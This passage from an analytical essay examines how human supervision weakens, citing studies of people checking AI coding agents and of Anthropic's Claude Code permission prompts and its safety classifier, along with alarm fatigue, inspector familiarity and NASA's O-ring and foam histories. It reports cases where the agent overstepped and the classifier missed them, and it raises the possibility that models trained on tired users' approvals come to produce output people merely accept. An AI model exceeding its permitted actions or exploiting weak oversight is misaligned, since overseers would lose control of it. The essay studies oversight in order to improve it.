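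But the same benchmark suggests that the volunteers weren't just saving effort. Those with the less reliable computer had over three times as much reason to look as those with the more reliable one, yet the two subgroups did not differ significantly. In the varying condition, the computer missed an average of 4.5 faults per block, between the two constant levels, and people caught far more than in either. One possible reason is that when reliability can change, each glance also helps a person judge how reliable the computer currently is. When reliability is constant, even if it is poor, people don't have that reason to look. The subgroups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two constant levels.

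### Programmers and a coding agent

AI coding agents make this problem common. A user describes a feature in ordinary language, and the agent writes the code, runs it and hands it over. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people who knew at least basic Python supervised such an agent.

Each participant completed two rounds of three short tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a visible defect that made an automatic check fail in another, and had a hidden defect but passed the check in the third. The researchers told participants beforehand that the check covered only basic functionality. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because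 the balance should then be zero.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers recorded an outcome. In 65 tasks, they did some checking beyond the automatic check. In 23 of these, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own work. In 40 others, people tested something specific to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 tasks and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects in other ways. Most of the failures came before detection, since people usually corrected the defects they detected. In government budgets, by contrast, the worst delays seem to come after detection.

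People who missed a hidden defect were usually confident in their work, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 misses (79%). High ratings are not very surprising, because participants handed in their code only once they were satisfied with it. But confidence was almost as high after misses as after successes, averaging 4.12 after misses and 4.30 after successes in the first round, so a manager could not use it to decide whose work needs a second look.

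Time spent was a better guide. People took an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although part of that difference must be a result of detection, since repairing a defect takes time. Skill also helped. Beginners resolved 17% of their hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

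Success varied most from defect to defect. Participants resolved 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of the defects in the hardest task. If each reviewer independently had those chances, two reviewers would catch the refund error 94% of the time, while ten would miss the harder defect 43% of the time. These rates are rough because they rest on about a dozen attempts per task. But they suggest that reviewers tend to miss some of the same defects, so adding reviewers may help as little as Ben's extra reviews did.

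### After feedback and after a failure

Between the rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed. The participants then resolved 51.4% of hidden defects, up from 27.8%.

| Step reached with a hidden defect | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 92% | 91% |
| Tested something specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
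| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

People checked about as often as before, but they chose better tests and understood the results better. Only the increases in recognition and resolution were statistically significant after adjusting for differences between tasks.

This is encouraging for the gradual claim, because the detection rate nearly doubled after people received private feedback on work that had harmed nobody. But everyone received the feedback, so practice alone could explain the improvement. The feedback may have taught people about the experiment as well as about supervision. One participant concluded from a failed solution that the tasks might contain traps, a suspicion that would be harder to sustain in a job where nobody sets traps.

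The study also offers a small test of shocks. People resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure briefly revived people's scrutiny and that a single success was enough to end it, though they call the evidence suggestive.

There are good reasons to doubt this explanation. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and the two groups had different mixes of easy and hard tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty, but they estimated each task's difficulty from about a dozen attempts, including some of those they were comparing. Visible failures also had no overall effect, since people resolved 39% of the hidden defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after.

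The size of the drop is also odd. If a failure sharpened attention only temporarily, resolution should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. For that to explain the drop, one correct task would have to leave people less alert than if nothing had ever failed. If the true rate were 39% and the tasks were independent, at most one success in 11 would occur about 3.5% of the time. That is only somewhat unusual in a study that made many comparisons. The improvement between rounds is much better evidence than the fading effect of failure, though neither is conclusive.

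### Approving and interrupting

Records from ordinary use cover far more people but contain less information about errors. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could let it approve its own actions automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience during that period. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% among users with about ten sessions.

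Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable account, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

The interruption rate is hard to interpret. A turn without permission prompts may contain more actions. If experienced users' turns are twice as long, 9% per turn means fewer interruptions per action than 5% did. People who approve each step can stop a bad action by refusing permission, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them, and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users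 may attempt harder tasks. People who dislike the product also rarely reach 750 sessions, so part of the trend may reflect who keeps using it.

Anthropic has also published two figures for how often users approve permission prompts, which is why secondary accounts disagree. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Both posts promote auto mode, a feature launched in March 2026 in which an automatic classifier, instead of the user, decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic doesn't say which users or months either figure covers, so the difference may not be a trend.

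The 97% approval rate for commands can't show whether people approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that many do. If 3% of the commands are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97%, and so does someone who rejects 3% at random. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are able to refuse, but a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a routine command does.

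To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts.

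These results come from Anthropic, which was making the classifier its default, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. The 13.6% figure may therefore be too low for real users. The fall during the session is more informative, but it has other possible explanations. Unless Anthropic chose the moment at random, testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through faster from the start. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the testers, so the fall could mean that they needed stronger evidence to raise an alarm after a long run of harmless prompts. In its engineering post, Anthropic reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who approves every action carefully.

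Researchers could test whether supervision is decaying or improving by planting commands that look dangerous but do nothing, at random moments in the real work of consenting users. They would follow the same people from their first session to their 750th and record hits, false alarms and whether each catch came before or after the action took effect. Experienced users should catch at least as many serious errors with fewer approvals if supervision is improving, and catch fewer or catch them later if it is decaying. Anthropic's usage data are consistent with either explanation. But if real users reject about as few dangerous commands as the testers did, they lose little by giving up step-by-step approval, and watching the work would not need to be very effective to improve on it.

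### Losing attention and losing skill

A supervisor who has stopped looking for errors may still know how to spot them. A shock can restore that supervisor's attention within minutes, but it can't restore skill that took years of practice to build, and a supervisor who has lost that skill can miss an error even when looking hard.

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can flag suspicious spots on the video. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

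No software was running in these procedures, so the doctors can't have been leaving the search to it. They may have become worse at recognising adenomas. They may also have got used to searching less hard because the software usually prompted them, and this loss of attention would continue when the software was off. The study was observational, and Gan and Gan point out that the mix of patients may have changed too.

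Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the same doctors recordings with known adenomas, some obvious and some subtle. Doctors who had stopped searching carefully would miss some of the obvious ones too, just as people in vigilance experiments miss even easy signals when their attention lapses. Doctors who had lost skill would mainly miss the subtle ones. The speed of recovery would also help distinguish the two, because effort can return in a day, while skill needs practice.

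Studies of pilots mostly support Bainbridge's worry about practice. In a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that recent flying practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flight experience did. But Gan and Gan cite simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014) in which pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. If thinking skills fade faster than manual control, supervisors who need to diagnose faults are more at risk than those who only need to steer.

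### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an AI agent degrades the abilities that oversight requires. An agent produces more material than its user can read and repeatedly asks for approval, so the user stops reading closely. The user also does less of the work and so loses the expertise needed to judge it. Developers may then train the next system on users' approvals, which would reward it for output that tired people accept. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a possibility and don't show that it has happened.

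The falling rejection rate among Anthropic's testers and the colonoscopy study support their claim, but the programming experiment is evidence against it. Its participants got better at finding hidden defects from the first round to the second, and those with more experience of AI agents did no worse than the others. If months of overseeing agents seriously damaged people's judgement, the experienced users should have done worse. The study had 36 participants and relied on self-reported experience, so it can't rule out a moderate effect, but it found no sign of a large one.

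Cancer detection by readers in the English breast screening programme holds steady through a batch, which also counts against the general claim. These readers examine every image themselves and regularly learn which cancers they missed. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who let AI do a task for them, such as writing an essay, rather than people who check its work. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that supervisors lose ability when they stop practising the underlying task and rarely find out what they missed. Many users of AI agents are in that position, but oversight doesn't inevitably lead to it.

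Mitchell and colleagues reject the argument that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent carries out a series of actions while the user tries to keep up. That difference is real, but their remedies assume that supervisors can keep or recover their abilities. They recommend regular work without AI and planted errors that test whether supervisors are paying attention. Bainbridge likewise wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. But she thought it a mistake to make the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Airport screening software reduces this problem by telling screeners immediately that a threat was planted.

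Organisations may not be willing to pay for such practice. Gan and Gan model an organisation that weighs the cost of training against the cost of missed errors. The better its automatic checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation trains its staff less. In their numerical example, an organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% for one with a weaker checker. When the checker fails, the first organisation's staff catch 21.5% of errors and the second's catch 75.0%.

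The model assumes no carelessness or inattention. The organisation foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because, with such a good checker, more practice would cost more than it saves. During an outage, its staff can raise their detection rate to 50.6% without any new skill by accepting false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5%, but they still miss about half of the errors. A frightened supervisor would probably loosen the criterion in this way after a shock.

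## Repeated warnings and repeated inspections

In Anthropic's test, people were less likely to reject a dangerous command once they had seen 50 or more prompts. They may have stopped noticing the prompts, or they may have decided that the prompts rarely mattered. The first is *habituation*, in which the response to a signal weakens, without any decision, as the signal recurs without consequence. The second is a *reasoned discount*, a judgement that the signal is usually false. Both would produce the same log of clicks, but they need different remedies. Either can affect a supervisor who repeatedly receives the same warning or visits the same site.

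### How a response wears off

Someone who moves into a flat beside a railway line may wake at the first night train. The train does no harm, and after a few weeks the person sleeps through it. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) summarises the leading theory of this habituation, which is that the brain forms a model of a signal at the first exposure, compares each later signal with that model, and suppresses the response if they match. Habituation differs from tiredness, which weakens responses to everything, so the habituated sleeper would still wake at an unfamiliar noise.

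The response can return after a break because the stored model fades. For example, the trains may wake the sleeper again after a two-week holiday. A changed signal also restores the response, because it no longer matches the model.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Imagine a hospital monitor that takes 1,000 readings, 10 of them while a patient is in danger. The alarm sounds for 95% of the dangerous readings and for 10% of the harmless ones, perhaps because a sensor has slipped. It therefore sounds about 9.5 times for a real danger and 99 times for nothing. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a given alarm is real is

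(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.088, or about 9%.

A nurse who knows this can reasonably treat the alarm as weak evidence and finish drawing up an injection before walking over. But a 9% chance that the alarm is real is too high to ignore. Answering is worthwhile if neglecting a real alarm is more than about ten times as bad as a wasted trip, which it surely is when a patient is in danger.

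A nurse who discounts alarms for good reason should change the discount only after learning something about the alarm's accuracy or the harm a miss can do. A weekend off or a new alarm tone shouldn't affect it, and even a real emergency should affect it only slightly. If 9 of the last 100 alarms were real and the next one is too, the nurse's estimate of the chance that an alarm is real should rise from 9% to about 10%. A nurse who then runs to every alarm for a month is not responding to the frequencies, although the nurse may have learned from the emergency how bad a miss can be.

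### Changing the look of a warning

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a computer security warning and kept falling after that. Activity fell less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

That study covered a single session, so Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Participants saw 40 different warnings four times a day and rated how serious each one was. Half the warnings always looked the same, while the other half appeared with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle or with a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some of them new each day, to separate habituation from general tiredness.

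People's eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points per warning on the first day and 7.4 on the fifth. The average fell by about a quarter of a point with each repetition within a day, or about three-quarters of a point from the first viewing to the fourth. It recovered by a little over a third of a point overnight, so roughly half of each day's loss remained the next morning. Attention declined more slowly for warnings whose appearance changed.

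Someone who has already read a warning has less need to read it again, so fewer glances don't prove carelessness. A second experiment therefore measured behaviour. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own phones from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these rules and risked losing course credit if they broke them too often. They saw about five warnings a day, and roughly a third listed a forbidden permission.

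At the start, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, those whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, while those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%.

The apps were harmless, so some of the decline could have come from students reasonably trusting the warnings less after breaking the rules and suffering nothing. But a new colour or animation gives no information about whether an app is dangerous, so this loss of trust should have been about the same in both groups. Of the 32-point fall with unchanging warnings, 21 points depended on the warnings' appearance and look like habituation. The other 11 could be habituation, a reasonable loss of trust or boredom with the task. Both groups started at 87%, which makes it less likely that the changing warnings were simply more alarming.

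Students also rejected more forbidden apps after a break of a day or more. This supports the habituation account and suggests that some attention returns even when no one's phone has been hacked. The overall decline continued, though, and changing the warnings' appearance only slowed it. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes as well.

### Reminders and alarms in medicine

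Evidence from doctors' offices fits a reasoned discount better. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The clinicians' software reminded them of recommended care, such as a vaccine or cancer screening, usually when they opened a patient's record. The typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. About a quarter of all reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

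Clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders. Acceptance was 10% lower, in relative terms, for every five percentage points higher the share of repeats among a clinician's reminders was, and 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit. These figures compare clinicians with one another, so they don't show that anyone's acceptance fell over time. To check for a fall, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance fell only for a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

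In a study by Ancker and colleagues, clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode its repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it the first time. This is consistent with clinicians reasonably discounting repeats, since a reminder in June gives the doctor little new information if the patient turned down the same test in March. But the study can't rule out habituation. The clinicians had already seen thousands of reminders in the same software, so they may have been habituated to the six new ones from the first day. Ancker and colleagues also cite a randomised study by Embi and Leonard (2012) in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. In their own study, Ancker and colleagues could not tell which overrides were mistakes.

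Hospital staff and researchers call it *alarm fatigue* when frequent alarms make people respond less, whatever the mechanism. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts from such monitors. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive effects and 4 found mixed effects. Some staff ignored alarms that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and some switched alarms off. These counts suggest the problem is common, but they don't show how often staff miss a real emergency because of it.

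The word "fatigue" can also mislead. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said of the hospital's unhelpful alerts that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved". The hospital would have to make the alerts more accurate and then persuade staff that they had improved, because more rest or a brighter colour would not help someone who doesn't rely on them.

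### Inspectors who return

In 2012, a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits. Auditors had certified the factory's working conditions only weeks earlier. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) cite this case in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* to show how much depends on auditors noticing and reporting problems. They then examine what influences the number of violations auditors record.

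A study examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. The auditors checked for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked exits. When the team included someone who had audited the factory before, it recorded 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 per audit instead of 6.5.

Another explanation is that factories improve between visits, and the records suggest that many do. Auditors found almost one fewer violation at a factory's second audit than at its first, and 2.8 fewer at its fourth. Short and colleagues separated this trend from the effect of a returning auditor by comparing audits of the same factory and adjusting for whether each was its second, third or later audit. The company assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably wasn't sending returning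 auditors to factories that were improving faster.

Recorded violations fell from one routine audit to the next without a disaster having to happen first, which favours the gradual claim. This trend is much larger than the effect of a familiar auditor. Some of the fall may reflect factories learning what to hide. Unannounced audits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could be chance, but this doesn't rule out hiding, because a factory can falsify its payroll records long before an audit.

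Restaurant inspections show a larger effect of familiarity. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied inspections in Florida and found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. Improvement by the restaurants can't explain the increase, because they would have to get worse just as the inspector changed.

Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit. A new inspector can also find more faults by recognising different ones. Suppose a kitchen has 12 lasting faults, and Cara recognises six while Dev recognises the other six. Cara reports six on her first visit. The owner repairs three, so she reports three on her second. Dev then takes over and reports six. The count has doubled, although neither inspector's attention has changed. Jin and Lee adjusted for differences in inspectors'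 criteria, but the adjustment removes this effect only if it accounts for which faults each inspector looks for, as well as how many each tends to report.

Inspectors may also grow close to managers and, as a favour, leave out violations they have seen. Short and colleagues could not separate this from reduced attention. They found that auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit instead of the buyer, so the auditors' commercial interests seem to matter too.

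Another Florida study suggests that inspectors also miss violations because they don't think to check for them. Lee and Jin, in *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance*, report that inspectors detected 11% more violations after the state introduced a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible ones. A reminder shouldn't make much difference to an inspector who deliberately overlooks violations as a favour to the owner, unless the device also makes omissions harder to hide.

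Researchers could test the two explanations, habituation and favours, by sending inspectors back after gaps of different lengths. Habituation should weaken during a long gap, while a friendship may survive it. A new inspector could also visit independently in the same week. If the familiar inspector had left out conspicuous violations, favours would be the more likely cause. The second visit would also show whether new inspectors find more real violations or just have a lower threshold for reporting them.

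### What the last visit does to the next one

Inspectors' reports also depend on the establishment they inspected just before. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting an establishment with poor or worsening compliance. The effect was stronger after an establishment's compliance had worsened than after it had improved.

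This resembles, on a very small scale, the claim that supervision catches errors only after shocks. Seeing one dirty kitchen made inspectors stricter at the next establishment, though it revealed little about how clean that establishment was. They may have searched harder or only lowered their threshold for citing a violation, and we can't tell which from citation counts.

Inspectors also cited fewer violations after spending more of the day on inspections, and when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. The effect of finishing time suggests that tiredness isn't the whole explanation, because inspectors who want to go home have a reason to stop looking even if they are still alert. The mammogram readers in the English trial did not measurably miss more cancers as they went through a batch, but a batch took them less than half an hour.

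Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the effect of a bad previous visit were twice as large and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared. Managers can address the schedule effects by scheduling fewer inspections near the end of the day. It would be harder to justify sending inspectors to a filthy kitchen first to make them stricter, because the owner of the next kitchen would face a different standard from everyone else.

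### Should supervisors rotate?

Short and colleagues recommend that companies regularly rotate the individual auditors who visit a factory. Some regulators go further and require companies to rotate whole firms. California's greenhouse gas rules, for example, require companies to change their emissions verification firm every six years.

The main argument against rotation comes from financial auditing, where longer tenure can raise quality because the auditor gets to know the client. In the first year, an auditor may not know which subsidiary usually records its sales late or which estimates the managers tend to shade, but by the fifth year may recognise an odd figure at once. This benefit is hard to measure by comparing companies that keep their auditors with companies that change them, because a company in trouble may be more likely to lose or replace its auditor. Its accounts could then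 look worse under the new auditor for reasons unrelated to tenure.

In the factory data, audit teams recorded more violations when their longest-serving member had more years at the auditing company, though each extra year added less. By the study's estimates, replacing a five-year veteran with someone who has one year's experience would reduce recorded violations by about 17%, while avoiding a familiar auditor would increase them by only 4%. Rotation is therefore likely to help only if the replacement is about as experienced.

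Rotating individuals within a firm has another advantage over rotating firms, because the new auditor can use the previous auditor's files and ask about the client. But it does not reduce the firm's incentive to keep a paying customer, which is the best reason for changing firms. Factory audits and restaurant inspections mostly follow standard checklists, so inspectors lose relatively little by not knowing the site, and rotating individuals looks worthwhile there. This evidence supports compulsory rotation of firms that audit complicated accounts much less strongly.

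Organisations can also vary the timing of inspections, since the people under inspection learn the pattern too. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) use a model to estimate that making inspections of care providers unpredictable could increase providers' effort as much as inspecting them 12% more often. This change would not require extra visits, and inspectors could keep their knowledge of each site.

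## How organisations come to accept warning signs

An inspector who grows used to a kitchen may stop seeing its faults. An organisation can also notice a fault every time, investigate it and carry on because it is judged tolerable each time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, meaning that an organisation comes to accept departures from its own standards. Her main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

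### The O-rings before Challenger

Two booster rockets, each a stack of steel segments, helped lift the shuttle. Two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each joint between segments. The secondary ring was meant to stop any hot gas that got past the primary one. The designers expected putty in the joint to keep the gas from ever touching either ring.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the problem with the booster joint to a test in 1977, four years before the first shuttle flight. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but in the test the joint bent open. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised Thiokol, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. A 1978 Marshall memo warned of catastrophic failure. Thiokol doubted that the bending mattered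 much, and the basic design did not change.

Once the shuttle was flying, the engineers repeated the steps Vaughan describes in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996). They found a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, formally accepted the risk and launched again. Each time, they compared the new damage with damage they had already accepted, so the standard shifted even though nobody had decided to change it.

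| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches | Nobody entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system |
| 10th, February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings in two joints | Thiokol calculated that a damaged ring would still seal |
| 15th, January 1985 | After unusual cold, gas had passed primary rings and heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
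| 17th, April 1985 | A primary ring had never sealed, and its secondary ring had eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |
| 22nd to 24th, October 1985 to January 1986 | Every flight had eroded rings | In December, Thiokol proposed closing the problem in the tracking system |

Vaughan explains in *System Effects* why engineers who saw this damage were not more alarmed. Some signals were mixed, because flights with undamaged seals followed flights with damaged ones. Others seemed weak because their circumstances, such as the cold before the 15th flight, looked unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became routine. NASA found burnt or heated joint seals in two of the first eight sets of boosters it recovered, and in 12 of the next 15.

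Part of this increase came from a safety check. Before each flight, technicians used air pressure to test the rings for leaks. They raised the pressure because putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and these holes directed hot gas at the primary ring. In the joints next to the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56% and then 88% as the pressure went up. Witnesses from both NASA and Thiokol said they had known the check could do this.

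The safety margin was also thin, at about 5%. After the 10th flight, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On the 17th flight, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. At a hearing after the accident, Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that such a large error for one joint should have cast doubt on the calculation for the others. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, answered that this ring had never been able to seal and that the weaker leak check had failed to reveal it. The joints between segments already had a stronger check, and later flights used it on the nozzle joints too.

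This near miss did start a correction. Thiokol set up a task force and sent NASA 43 possible designs for the joints between segments. But the shuttle kept flying, and in October 1985 a Thiokol manager wrote "HELP!" at the start of a report on the task force's delays.

Warnings also lost detail on their way up. After the 15th flight, an 18-page briefing at Marshall identified cold as a concern. The one-page version for headquarters left out temperature and called the risk acceptable, partly because of the backup ring, which NASA had officially stopped counting on in December 1982. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*. Senior managers depend on a project's own analysis to judge the project, so they can miss a problem even when nobody conceals it.

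On the eve of Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Thiokol's management overruled them, and the Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice. That evening, managers looked at temperatures for only the seven flights with damage in the joints between segments. The temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern.

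Including the undamaged flights in the analysis would have revealed a link between low temperature and O-ring damage before Challenger launched with its joints at 31°F. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with 3 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 0.4%.

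### Foam before Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing. The damage destroyed the shuttle on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a history much like that of the O-rings.

NASA's original requirements prohibited the space shuttle's external fuel tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle. The heat-resistant tiles had to withstand an impact of only 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly that of a penny dropped from a foot. The first flight damaged so many tiles that NASA replaced more than 300.

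In 1983, a large piece of foam came off near the struts that joined the shuttle to its tank. NASA classed this as an anomaly to resolve before the next flight, but repaired the tiles and closed the case without correcting the foam loss. After another loss in 1990, engineers made vent holes in the foam to release trapped gas. In 1992, foam from the same area caused the most extensive tile damage so far. One NASA office called this an accepted risk, while another said it was not a safety issue. By 1993, reviewers were closing cases of foam loss as "in-family", meaning within previous experience.

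In October 2002, a chunk of foam from the same place hit one of the boosters. For the first time, managers did not classify a foam loss from there as an anomaly. They asked for an analysis, but its deadline slipped until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. At a briefing for the first of those flights, part of the case for launching was that foam had never done dangerous damage in 112 flights. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that foam would not come off there again, using 61 flights and leaving out three earlier losses. The accident investigation board later found that foam had come off there on 7 of the 72 flights with adequate images, or about 10%.

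NASA knew about four of the six earlier losses from that area and treated them as a maintenance problem. The board discovered the other two only when it had the old images re-examined.

NASA didn't accept every anomaly in this way. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that NASA stopped launching, sometimes for months, over wiring malfunctions and cracked metal parts that could clearly lead to the loss of a mission. So the same organisation, under similar pressures, corrected some errors without waiting for a disaster. With both the O-rings and the foam, the link between the visible damage and the loss of a shuttle seemed doubtful.

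### What 24 successes can prove

Challenger's last flight was the shuttle's 25th, and the first 24 had all returned safely. If the risk of losing the shuttle is *p* on every flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^24. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

The perfect record was therefore compatible with a risk as high as about 12% per flight, at 95% confidence. At that risk, one programme in twenty would complete 24 flights without losing a shuttle.

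In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA estimates of the risk ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The record of 24 straight successes had a 79% chance of occurring if the engineers were right and nearly a 100% chance if the managers were. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should, after those successes, have given the managers' estimate only a 56% chance of being right.

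The calculation also assumes that every flight is equally risky. Successful launches at 53°F or above are weak evidence about a launch at 31°F. And if we count only lost shuttles, the 17th flight was as successful as a flight with clean rings, even though a damaged backup ring was holding back the gas. The condition of the rings was much better evidence of the risk than the number of safe landings.

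### When a near miss looks like success

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that people count such events as successes and so feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors judged a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. The mission succeeded in one version, was saved by luck after a design flaw caused trouble in another, and failed in a third. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and lower after the failure, although the manager's decisions were the same in all three.

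In another experiment, participants operated an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive on through a likely sandstorm, which had a 40% chance of wrecking the wheels. About three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of those without this information. Both groups said they understood that the risk was 40%. Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen later reported the results in the *Harvard Business Review*.

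Past survival can be a good reason to lower an estimate of risk, but the estimate would have to fall a lot to justify such a difference in behaviour. If the 40% came from 8 failures in 20 storms, three more storms without damage would reduce it only to 8 in 23, or 35%. The difference is therefore hard to explain as sensible learning, though participants in the experiment weren't risking a real rover.

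In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. After a hurricane, for instance, a householder could focus on the fact that the house was undamaged or that a tree fell just beside it.

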